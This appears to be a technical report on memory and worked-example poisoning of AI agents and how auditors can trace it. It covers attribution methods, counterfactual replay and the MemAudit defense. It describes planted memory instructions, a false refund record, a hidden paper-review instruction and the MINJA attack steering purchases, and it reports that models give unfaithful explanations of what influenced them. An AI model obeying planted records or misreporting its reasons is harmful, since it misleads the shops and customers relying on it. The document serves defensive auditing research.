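Cisco found a related weakness in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by one of the people involved, explains that a routine software installation could place malicious text in the agent's persistent memory. The text could then influence work on other projects, even after the user restarted the computer. Claude Code included user memories in its system prompt, which gave them a lot of authority. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the prompt. This case was also a finding by researchers, not an attack on a real user.

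According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Unit 42 reported in April 2026 that a starter toolkit for another Amazon agent service created default permissions that let any agent read and alter the memory of every other agent in the same account. Amazon responded that these permissions "should never be used in a production system". If a company kept them, an auditor could not assume that an agent's memories came only from its own work.

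### What the OWASP and MITRE listings mean

In December 2025, OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, included "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its list of ten risks for AI agents. The list reflects the judgement of more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, according to OWASP (2025). The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes the ten risks as "not theoretical". Its example for this entry is an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, a kind of attack that security researchers have demonstrated. The post gives no incident counts, so the list does not show how often such attacks happen. OWASP publishes a separate round-up of incidents, which it says is not meant to be exhaustive.

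MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) shows that it added memory poisoning in September 2025. In the same release, MITRE began to grade each technique by the evidence for its use:

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting |
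| Demonstrated | It worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system |
| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real incident |

In its July data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) grades memory poisoning as Demonstrated. It gives its highest grade to some other attacks involving agents, including using an agent's tools to steal or destroy data.

Microsoft had linked its field observations to this ATLAS technique five months earlier. MITRE's entry gives no reason for the grade. It may be that the definition of Realized requires a threat actor, and Microsoft described the companies as legitimate businesses. Another possible reason is the lack of evidence that the companies' attempts changed any recommendations.

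The listings give security teams a common name for the problem and a reason to test for it, but they provide little information about example stores. The ATLAS entry describes an attacker adding instructions or preferences to memory and does not mention stored examples. Its broader category covers any manipulation of an agent's context, so it could include a false refund case.

The companies that Microsoft identified tried to plant preferences and claims about their products, some of them complete marketing copy, and Unit 42 planted instructions. None of the field observations or demonstrations above involved planted worked examples, so these sources contain no confirmed case in which someone changed a deployed agent's behaviour through a stored example.

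### Who can add examples, and what the logs contain

Whether a company would notice such a case depends partly on the product it uses. Google's Example Store is designed for frequent changes. Google Cloud advises developers to write a new example whenever an agent behaves unexpectedly, and its instructions include no approval step before the example takes effect. Agents built with Google's development kit retrieve examples automatically, but in other applications the developer's code has to request them.

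LangSmith, a commercial platform from LangChain, offers a similar feature. LangChain's *Dynamic few shot example selection* describes how developers can set up a dataset that software searches for examples matching each incoming request. People can add examples by hand, but LangChain says its software can also generate them automatically from records of the agent's past work. So a customer's request could become an example for later customers, perhaps without anyone at the company having read it.

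Developers can check changes to a dataset before they take effect. According to LangChain's *langsmith.client.Client.index_dataset*, a reference page for programmers, the search covers the latest version by default, so it reflects all additions, edits and deletions. A developer can instead choose a particular version, such as one that a colleague has reviewed. This would make changing examples more like an ordinary software release, but corrections would take effect more slowly.

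The products also record different things. The table is based on documentation from Google and LangChain, including Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, and on Unit 42's description of the Amazon service.

| Service | Changes to stored records | Records retrieved for a request |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Example Store | Absent from the list of operations in the audit logs | Search results include example IDs and similarity scores, which a developer can save |
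| Google's agent memory | Always logged | Logged only if the customer turns this on |
| LangSmith datasets | Every change creates a new version | The search returns the matching examples, which a developer can save |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | A trace feature covers memory interactions | Invocation logs record every prompt and response |

Google's list does not include Example Store operations. Google may still record them, but a company that relies on the standard audit logs should check whether it does before it needs the information. Under the default settings for Google's agent memory, an auditor could see that someone created or altered a memory, but not which requests later retrieved it.

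An auditor could use LangSmith's version history to reconstruct what an agent received, by opening the dataset as it stood when the agent acted and repeating the search. This works only if the company saved the original request and has not changed the search method or its settings. Even then, the result may differ from what the model received. The Amazon service's invocation logs contain the prompt itself, so the auditor would not have to reconstruct it.

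These are features that companies can use, and the documentation does not show how many do.

### Why missing reports are weak evidence

Poor records make it hard to know whether harmful examples are rare or merely go unreported. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates the problem. Suppose there are only two possibilities, equally likely at the outset: either ten companies have had an agent misled by a bad stored example, or none has. Suppose also that a company notices half of such cases, traces 20% of those it notices to the example, and publishes half of those it traces. The chance that any one case leads to a public report is then

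0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

and the chance that all ten cases go unreported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Hearing of no cases should therefore lower the probability that the ten exist only from 50% to about 37%.

If better logs let companies trace 80% of the cases they notice, the chance that any one case is reported rises to 0.2. The chance that all ten go unreported would then be only about 11%, and an absence of reports would lower the probability that the cases exist to about 10%. A lack of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against such cases when companies can trace their agents' mistakes.

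Planted examples are also harder to spot than the advertising that Microsoft found. Its researchers could search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source" because the links contained the instructions. A false record of a kettle refund contains no such words and looks like any other refund record. The customer who gets the money has little reason to complain, and the shop may see only a slight rise in refunds.

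Honest mistakes are even less likely to appear in a list of security incidents. If an employee uploads a bad example and the agent starts making poor decisions, a colleague may upload a better one, as Google's guidance recommends. The company would probably treat this as routine maintenance, even if the bad example had affected hundreds of customers.

Deleting an assistant's memories can also destroy evidence. Microsoft advises users to delete memories they don't recognise and to consider clearing an assistant's memory if they have clicked questionable links. This protects later conversations, but nobody can check afterwards whether a deleted memory influenced earlier advice unless the service keeps old versions or the user saved a copy.

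## Tests of methods that score each example's influence on an answer

If the shop kept a copy of the prompt in which its agent decided to refund the kettle, an auditor can remove records from that prompt and test whether the model still favours a refund. Attribution methods use such experiments to score each record's influence on the answer, or estimate the scores with fewer experiments. They analyse one prompt and one answer, so for an agent they cover a single step of a run.

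The auditor keeps the recorded answer fixed and calculates v(R), the probability of that answer when the prompt contains the set of records R, for different choices of R. Each calculation takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the prompt and the answer together without generating anything. This takes less computation than generating a new answer, but it requires the probability of each token, which some commercial services do not provide.

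The auditor also has to choose which words to score. If an agent writes a long justification before it issues a refund, the probability of the whole text depends mostly on the justification's wording, so a record that supplied only a stock phrase could get the highest score. Scoring only the refund command avoids this.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out compares the full prompt with a prompt that lacks one record. If N is the set of all records in the prompt, the score of record i is

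LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the auditor starts with no records and adds them one at a time. Each record gets credit for the change in probability when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n records, this is

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

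The sum covers every set R that does not contain i, and |R| is the number of records in R. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the records in R come before i.

Now suppose the prompt contains two copies of a false kettle refund, E and F, and the model always pays if it sees at least one copy and never pays if it sees neither. Leave-one-out gives E a score of 1 − 1 = 0, and F also gets 0, so the records that caused the refund appear to have done nothing. The Shapley value averages each record's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. If E is added first, it raises the probability of a refund from 0 to 1 and F adds nothing. The reverse happens if F is added first. Each record therefore scores 1/2, and the two scores add up to the full effect.

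The Shapley value is ambiguous in another way. Suppose instead that the model pays only if it sees both records, perhaps because one shows a refund for a kettle and the other a refund for a late claim. Each still gets 1/2. A simpler score, the probability of the answer when a record is the only one in the prompt, does distinguish the two situations:

| Score for each record | Either record is enough | Both records are needed |
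|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Record alone in the prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Removing the record changes nothing in one situation and prevents the refund in the other, so its Shapley value of 1/2 does not mean that removal would halve the chance of a refund. An auditor learns more from calculating all three scores than from any one of them.

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 forward passes. An exact Shapley value requires computing v for every subset, which takes 1,024 passes for ten records and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Researchers therefore usually average over a few random orders, each taking about n passes. But many agents retrieve only two to four examples, and the exact calculation takes only 16 passes for four. The faster methods below matter more when the prompt contains dozens of records or a long history.

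### What counts as a good score

Most published tests of attribution scores measure how well the scores predict what happens when someone removes parts of the prompt, or whether the highest scores go to text that the researchers planted. Auditors often have the harder task of explaining an ordinary decision, where nobody planted anything and the right explanation is unknown.

### Predicting the effect of removals

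ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a *linear surrogate*, a simple formula that imitates the model's behaviour on one prompt. The software draws random subsets of the records, keeping each record with a probability of one half, and calculates v for each subset. It then looks for weights w that make

w₀ + (sum of wᵢ over the records present)

as close as possible to the measured values. The weight wᵢ is the score of record i. ContextCite uses 64 random subsets by default, however many records there are, and it needs token probabilities but no access to the model's internals.

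In the example with two duplicates, a plain fit of this kind gives each copy 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. With more copies, the scores fall faster than the Shapley value does. If there are five copies and any one is enough, a copy makes a difference only when the random draw has removed the other four, so each scores 1/16, while its Shapley value is 1/5. The linear form also assumes that contributions add, which is only approximately true inside the model.

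A separate surrogate for every answer is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced the cost with a method called AT2, which uses the attention weights that a model computes anyway. Averaging these weights over all attention heads gives a poor guide to influence in some models, because only some heads retrieve relevant content. AT2 learns how much each head should count:

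score(i) = Σ θₕ · aₕ(i)

Here aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to record i while the model produces the answer, and θₕ is that head's learned coefficient. The researchers learned the coefficients from 32 random removals for each of 2,000 training examples, which took about 64,000 forward passes. This has to be done only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as one forward pass, but it requires access to the model's internals.

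The tests used 400 examples from each of several datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news or answered questions about documents, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered questions after writing out its thoughts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts of the prompt, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. On both measures, AT2 did about as well as surrogates that need at least 32 forward passes for every answer. It also worked about as well with coefficients learned from a general dataset as with those learned for the task.

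These are good results for predicting the effects of removing text, but the parts of the prompt were sentences or single tokens from documents, not worked examples. The software also hid the removed text from the model's attention instead of deleting it, so the remaining text kept its position.

### Finding planted text

When researchers plant a text and the model then gives the answer they wanted, they know which text a method should find. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test a faster way of searching long prompts. The method, also called TracLLM, scores groups of texts before it scores single ones. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, for example, it first splits them into eight groups of 25, calculates a Shapley value for each group, and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It then halves those groups, scores the ten halves, and again keeps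 five. After at most six rounds in total, each remaining group is a single text. For each random order in which texts are added, this takes at most 58 measurements instead of 200.

Averaging can hide a text that matters only in combination with another, so TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, such as the top 20%. It also scores each text with several methods, including leave-one-out and scoring the text on its own, and keeps the highest score. Wang and colleagues proved that the search finds every responsible text in two idealised cases, one where any of those texts is enough to produce the answer and one where all of them are needed. The proof uses Shapley values and assumes that the search returns at least as many texts as are responsible. The method normally needs token probabilities, but a variant compares the wording of new answers with the original one, so it works with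 services that return only text.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights to find planted text. Most of a text's tokens get little meaningful attention, so AttnTrace averages only the five tokens in each text that get the most. Several texts that support the same answer also divide the attention between them, much as the matching examples did in Gao and Gao's experiments. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the texts, so that duplicates are in the prompt together less often. The method needs access to the model's internals, but no training.

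The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B. In the test with planted instructions, the researchers inserted five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer into documents averaging about 11,000 words. In the test with planted false facts, they added five misleading texts per question to a database, and the retriever returned 50 texts from it. Every method selected five texts, and precision is the share of these that were planted.

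| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, planted false facts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each text alone in the prompt | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
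| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out did badly because, as with the two kettle records, each planted text could produce the wrong answer without the others, so removing one changed little. Planting several such texts also favours the method that tests each text alone, which matched TracLLM on planted instructions in about a hundredth of the time. These results do not show that leave-one-out would miss a single bad record with no duplicates.

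The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ContextCite, because the researchers gave it 500 random subsets instead of its default 64 to match TracLLM's computing time. It would be much faster in ordinary use. AT2 beat the plain average of attention on planted instructions but did worse on false facts. The AttnTrace researchers think the attention heads that matter may vary by task. AT2's own tests suggested otherwise, but they measured how well it predicted the effect of removing text from prompts with nothing planted in them, and a method can do well on that measure but worse at finding planted text.

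A harder test used two texts that led to the wrong answer only when used together. One contained a false claim from an entertainment magazine, and the other told the model to believe the magazine. AttnTrace found 99% of these texts in about 9 seconds per answer, and TracLLM found 91% in 150 seconds. With pairs of planted instructions, both methods found 98%.

Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace on answers from closed models. These models' attention weights are not available, so the researchers ran each prompt and answer through Llama-3.1-8B and used its attention weights instead. With the planted instructions, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 60% of the time, which fell to 0% after the researchers removed the five texts that AttnTrace identified. With planted false facts, the rate fell from 42% to 4%, the same as without an attack. Results were similar for models from Google, Anthropic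 and DeepSeek. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed a scientific paper of about 18,000 words that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and gave its highest score to the passage containing the instruction.

A stand-in model probably works well here because a direct instruction or an explicit false fact affects most models similarly. But when two refund precedents conflict, Llama might rely on one and the deployed model on the other, in which case Llama's attention would explain Llama's decision rather than the deployed model's.

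One test came closer to an example store. The researchers placed three records from the AgentPoison attack in EHRAgent's memory, and the agent retrieved 50 records for each request. AttnTrace identified the malicious records with high precision and recall. But AgentPoison's records contain optimised trigger phrases, so they may be easier to find than a false precedent in ordinary language.

All these methods rank texts and return a fixed number of them, so they return five texts even if the prompt is harmless. An auditor needs another way to tell whether any of those texts is harmful. A separate detector can check them for planted instructions. One detector, DataSentinel, flagged every long harmless prompt when it examined the whole text, but only 6% when it examined just the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. When limited to those passages, it also missed up to 21% of attacks.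 Such a detector looks for instructions, so it can miss a false refund record that contains none.

### Scores designed for demonstrations

Other methods score worked examples in particular, but many of them measure an example's general usefulness and not its effect on one answer. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, tried many random sets of examples and defined the influence of an example as

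influence(i) = average accuracy of prompts with i − average accuracy of prompts without i

They applied this to nine tasks and to models with 6 to 30 billion parameters from the LLaMA, OPT and GPT-Neo families. On one task, LLaMA-13B was 16.3% more accurate with examples from the most influential group than with those from the least influential. Choosing influential examples usually beat choosing at random, but on a test of word meanings, OPT-30B scored 52.5% with the influential examples and 54.8% with random ones.

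The amount of computation depends on the size of the store and the number of test questions. Nguyen and Wong had 400 candidate examples, used each in at least 30 prompts on average, and measured accuracy on 200 questions. If each prompt held 20 examples, that would take 600 prompts and 120,000 combinations of prompt and question. The scores can be reused for many later questions, so the method is better suited to reviewing a store regularly than to investigating one decision.

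*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) estimates Shapley values for examples by adding them to a prompt in random orders and recording how accuracy on a set of questions changes each time. The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-J, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 3's accuracy at recognising toxic comments was 86.7% after they added high-scoring examples and 21.0% after they added low-scoring ones, so the scores captured large differences in usefulness.

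The method was less impressive at finding errors. The researchers mislabelled 10 of 100 examples and checked how many of these were among the 20 with the lowest scores. In the test with toxic comments and GPT-3.5, seven were in that group using Shapley scores and six using leave-one-out, compared with two expected by chance.

*DETAIL* (Zhou et al., 2024) scores each example's influence on the answer to a single question. It builds on the theory that a model reading examples does something similar to training on them. The method takes the model's internal vector just before each example's label and fits a regression that predicts the labels from these vectors. It then calculates how the regression's error on the question would change if one example counted slightly more. This requires access to the model's internals and takes one forward pass and a few seconds of calculation.

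The researchers tested this on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B, mostly with 20 examples per prompt. They replaced the labels with meaningless letters so the models had to learn the task from the examples. In one experiment, they removed half the examples and measured accuracy on 120 questions. Vicuna's accuracy at judging whether sentences were subjective was 74.7% when they removed the lowest-scoring half and 65.4% when they removed a random half. Scoring took 5 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for LIME, a method similar to ContextCite. Choosing examples for GPT-3.5 using Vicuna's scores raised its accuracy by an average of 17.9 points over random choice on four tasks. The scores used to select examples added up influence over 20 questions, so these results show that the scores identified useful examples, but not that they explained any one answer.

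The most thorough check against real removals used tabular models, which read labelled rows of a table and then predict the label of a new row. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, also fitted a regression to a model's internal vectors. Their method, TICDA, gives the influence of example i on question q as

s(i, q) = (m_q · H⁻¹ m_i) · (r_q · r_i)

where m is the internal vector, r is the regression's error, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how the vectors vary across the examples. The first factor is a measure of similarity. If it is positive, an example helps when the regression errs in the same direction on the example and on the question, because correcting one error also reduces the other.

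Benihaddadene and colleagues compared these scores with exhaustive leave-one-out on 38 datasets with up to 4,096 examples. The rank correlation was 0.79 for the model TabDPT and 0.67 for the model TabICL. An approximate version of DemoShapley reached 0.91 for TabDPT and 0.65 for TabICL but took far longer. DETAIL was as quick as TICDA, but its correlations were slightly negative.

TICDA's good correlations are for *self-influence*, which measures how poorly the other examples support an example's own label. When the researchers scored influence on separate questions, the correlation for TabICL fell to 0.33. Self-influence can find suspicious records, but an auditor investigating a particular refund needs to know which examples influenced that decision. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard, because a method that reproduced it exactly would give duplicate records a score of zero.

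TICDA assumes that removing one example barely changes how the model represents the others. The researchers found a change of only about 0.5% with 4,096 examples, but the assumption would be much less safe for an agent with two precedents in its prompt. DETAIL's designers built it for language model prompts, so its failure on tables is likewise weak evidence of how well it works on prompts.

None of these four studies tested a current language model. The newest models they used were GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and TICDA's tests used no language model. AttnTrace traced answers from more recent models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, and those tests involved finding planted text.

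### Asking the model which examples it used

An agent's own account of which precedent it followed may be unreliable, though asking for one would be much simpler than scoring each example's influence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The pattern changed the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations did not mention it.

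Models that write out long reasoning before answering have a similar problem. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which the written reasoning ignored hints in the prompt or gave elaborate but false justifications for answers that followed incorrect hints. This research includes *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 paper also mentions evidence that the reasoning may be more faithful on difficult tasks, so its reliability probably varies.

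Wei and colleagues compared models' own rankings of influence with rankings based on removal. They split the prompt, reasoning and answer into units, mostly sentences. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit at a time, measures how the probability of every later unit changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of units. The method needs token probabilities but not the model's internals.

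For comparison, the researchers asked each model to rank the earlier units by their importance for a later one. They also asked GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that had not written the reasoning. To judge a ranking, they removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, and recorded how much the log-probability of the later unit fell. A higher number in the table means the ranking found units with a larger effect. The results are for school maths problems, and those for the models' rankings come from the better of two prompts.

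| Source of the ranking | DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| The model itself | 107.3 | 117.8 | 61.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

The models' own rankings did roughly half as well as AttriCoT or worse. Some of that gap is expected, since AttriCoT and the test both rely on removals. The models also did slightly or clearly worse than GPT-OSS, an outside model, in all four cases. This result is more informative, because the models should have done better than GPT-OSS if they had special knowledge of how they reached an answer. However, the models tested are small, and stronger ones may report their influences better.

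Self-reports also did badly in the tests with planted text. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to cite the texts that supported its answer. When the planted texts contained false facts, 68% of the texts it cited were planted, but when they contained instructions, only 22% were. A model may cite a text that supports its answer even if a different text caused that answer. An attacker can also plant an instruction to cite something else.

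A model's account can still help an auditor choose which records to test. If the agent writes that it followed the kettle case, the auditor can remove that record and measure the effect. If the agent does not mention the record, that is weak evidence that the record did not influence the answer.

Written reasoning also complicates removal. Suppose the agent writes "a similar kettle was refunded on day 41" and then issues the refund. If the auditor deletes case E from the prompt but leaves this sentence, the refund remains probable, and case E gets a low score. AttriCoT scores every pair of units, so an auditor could trace the refund to the sentence and the sentence to case E. The auditor could instead delete case E and have the model write its reasoning again, but this takes more compute and can produce different reasoning by chance.

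### Explaining ordinary decisions

An ordinary decision may not depend on any single example. Gupta and colleagues' agent often succeeded with any example or with none, but a method that ranks examples would still put one first. Before interpreting the ranking, an auditor should compare the probability of the decision with all the examples and with none. If the two are nearly equal, the examples may have had little effect, or their effects may have cancelled out. Adding the examples one at a time can distinguish these possibilities.

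The attribution tests above mostly remove text, so they do not show how well the scores predict the effect of replacing it. To learn whether the agent would have refused if case E had recorded a refusal, the auditor would have to edit the record and measure the probability of a refund again.

Wang and colleagues examined a case somewhat closer to ordinary behaviour, in which Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. TracLLM identified the source, a joke comment on Reddit that the search had retrieved. Nobody had planted the comment to mislead the model, so the case shows that these methods can also trace accidental errors. But the advice was so odd that anyone reading the retrieved texts could have found its source. By contrast, a refund on day 45 could come from a precedent, the wording of the customer's request, or the model's own tendency to be lenient, and no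 one knows in advance what the correct scores would be.

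## Tests of tracing an agent's action back to a stored record

An agent handling a kettle refund usually takes several steps. It might read the claim, look up the order, check the returns policy, write that the shop refunded a similar kettle on day 41, issue the refund and then email the customer. The model receives a new prompt at each step, and each prompt contains what the agent wrote and saw earlier. The attribution methods in the previous section score the records in only one of these prompts. To find out whether a stored record led to the refund, an auditor has to follow the record's influence through the whole run.

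### Why the last step is a poor place to look

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives a similar example. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and sends the customer a polite message. The refund step only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier, so an auditor who blames the refund step misses that decision.

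Retrieved records can also have a delayed effect. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, found that in 51.8% of the cases where a coding agent with memory acted on a retrieved record, it first did so at a later step than the one at which it received the record. If the agent retrieves new records before every action, the influential record may have left the prompt by the time the agent acts on it, and scoring the final prompt would miss it.

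Reading an agent's log does not reliably identify the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that the best method named the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. It proposes changing a step and running the agent again to see whether the outcome changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for the same kind of test in its title. For a stored record, this test, called counterfactual replay, would mean changing the record and running the agent again.

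### Removing a record from the prompt or from the store

An auditor can delete a record from a saved prompt and leave everything else unchanged, or delete it from the store and let the retriever search again, in which case the next-best record takes its place. The two tests can give opposite results.

Suppose the refund agent retrieves only one record (k = 1). The store contains three near-identical false records of kettle refunds, E1, E2 and E3, whose similarities to the new request are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The next closest is case A, the refused blender claim, at 0.96. The agent pays whenever it retrieves a false record and refuses otherwise.

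| What the auditor removes | Record in the prompt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | E1 | Refund |
| E1, from the saved prompt | None | Refusal |
| E1, from the store | E2 | Refund |
| E1 and E2, from the store | E3 | Refund |
| E1, E2 and E3, from the store | A | Refusal |

Deleting E1 from the saved prompt stops the refund, so this test identifies E1 as a cause. Deleting E1 from the store doesn't stop the refund, because the retriever returns E2 instead. Deleting only E2 or only E3 doesn't stop it either, because the retriever still returns E1. An auditor who tests one store deletion at a time will therefore conclude that none of the three false records caused the refund. Duplicates within a single prompt cause the same problem for leave-one-out tests, but here the copies never appear in a prompt together.

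Both results are correct. The first test shows that the agent relied on E1 in this run. The second shows that deleting E1 would not have prevented the refund, which the shop needs to know before it repairs the record store. To find a repair that works, the auditor can keep deleting whichever record the retriever returns until the decision changes.

Both kinds of deletion can also mislead. Deleting a record from the prompt leaves the agent with fewer examples than usual, so the record can appear to be the cause when any other example would have had the same effect, as was often the case for Gupta and colleagues' agent. Deleting a record from the store brings a new one into the prompt, and the new record may itself change the decision. If a harmless record were in the prompt and E1 ranked next, deleting the harmless record would bring in E1 and cause a refund.

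An auditor can avoid both problems by editing the record in place, for instance by changing the outcome of the old kettle case from a refund to a refusal. The number of examples stays the same, and so does the ranking if the search key does not include the outcome. Xiong and colleagues did something similar when they replaced their driving agent's saved paths with correct ones.

### What a replay needs

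A faithful replay requires more information than most logs contain:

| What the operator has to save | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The text the model received at each step, with the identifier and version of every record | The store may now hold a newer version, or the agent may have seen only part of the record |
| The order of the records | A different order can change the decision |
| The store as it stood at the time, with the encoder and search settings | These determine which record takes a vacant place |
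| The model version and its settings | Another version may follow examples more or less closely |
| The result of every tool call | The order database may have changed since |

Xu and colleagues built a recorder that illustrates the first item. It captures requests at the point where the software calls the model, because some frameworks insert memories into a request without saving them in the conversation history. It logs where each record appeared in the request and whether the agent received all of it or only the beginning. It also logs when the software removes or rewrites earlier messages.

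In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) identify every piece of logged text by its event, the field within that event and the range of characters. Their software also links a tool's output to a later tool call if the same file path, web address or identifier appears in both. They point out that such a link shows only that the text recurs, not that the output caused the call.

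Tool results are hard to reproduce when the agent acts differently in the replay. As long as the agent repeats its original actions, the software can supply the saved results. If the agent instead asks the customer for a photograph of the leak, the log contains no reply. The auditor then needs a simulated customer, and a test copy of the shop's systems so that the replay doesn't issue real refunds. Researchers avoid much of this difficulty because their agents already work in simulated environments.

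One replay is rarely enough, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. If the agent would pay a certain claim in half of all runs, whatever records it saw, a single replay without E1 would have a 50% chance of ending in a refusal and wrongly implicating E1. Taking the majority of three runs does not help, because the majority would also be a refusal half the time. The auditor has to compare how often the agent pays the claim when E1 is in the prompt with how often it pays when E1 is left out.

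If those rates were 60% and 20%, then 20 runs of each kind would usually reveal the difference. The standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.14

so a difference of 0.40 would be almost three standard errors. Testing four retrieved records separately in this way takes 100 full runs, 20 with every record present and 20 without each one.

### MemAudit's two scores

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replay can find planted records after an agent has done something harmful. The method, also called MemAudit, starts from harmful outputs that someone has already noticed, ranks the stored records by how suspicious they are, and removes those at the top.

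The first of its two scores comes from replay. For a record m and one harmful output, it is

replay(m) = h(original output) − h(output after removing m)

where h is 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it is not. A record therefore scores 1 if removing it stops the harm and 0 if the harm continues. The method tests every record that the agent retrieved for that output, then adds up each record's scores over all the harmful outputs. It deletes nothing until it has finished scoring, so removing one record cannot affect the scores of others.

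The second score measures how badly a record fits with similar records in the store:

inconsistency(m) = Σ w(m, n) · sim(m, n)

The sum covers the neighbouring records n, and sim is the similarity in meaning between n and m. The weight w measures how strongly m and n contradict each other, as judged by a separate model that compares pairs of texts. A false record of a kettle refund would get a high score if the most similar cases all ended in refusals.

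MemAudit rescales both scores and combines them:

suspicion(m) = 0.6 · replay(m) + 0.4 · inconsistency(m)

If both measures run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, a record that caused the harm but contradicts nothing gets 0.6, while one that strongly contradicts its neighbours but had no effect on the output gets at most 0.4.

The tests used MINJA, the attack in which a user's ordinary requests lead the agent to write malicious records itself. In the question-answering test, the planted records led the agent to give the wrong answer letter whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping test, they steered an agent looking for a toothbrush toward a particular product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought it. Planted records made up 20% of the store in the first test and 15% in the second. The table shows the attack success rate before deletion and after deleting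 records chosen by different methods.

| Test and model | Before | Random choice | Replay score only | Inconsistency score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
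| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Deleting the same number of records at random had little effect, so the improvement came from choosing the right ones. Two simpler rules, deleting the most frequently retrieved records or those that most contradicted their neighbours, left attack success rates between 52% and 79%. Neither of MemAudit's scores was enough alone, but using both together nearly always stopped the attack.

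### How far the zeros can be trusted

The 0.6 weight probably makes these results look better than they would on a new attack. Tan and colleagues tried four weights on the same tasks they report, and 0.6 was the best in all six rows. With GPT-4o on the question-answering test, the attack succeeded 34% of the time at a weight of 0.4, 0% at 0.6 and 29% at 0.8. An operator facing an unfamiliar attack would not know which weight to use, and a slightly different one could let about a third of the attacks succeed.

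The paper also reports one result inconsistently. For DeepSeek on the question-answering test with 20% planted records, the main table gives a success rate of 10% after auditing, but a later table on the effect of contamination gives 0%.

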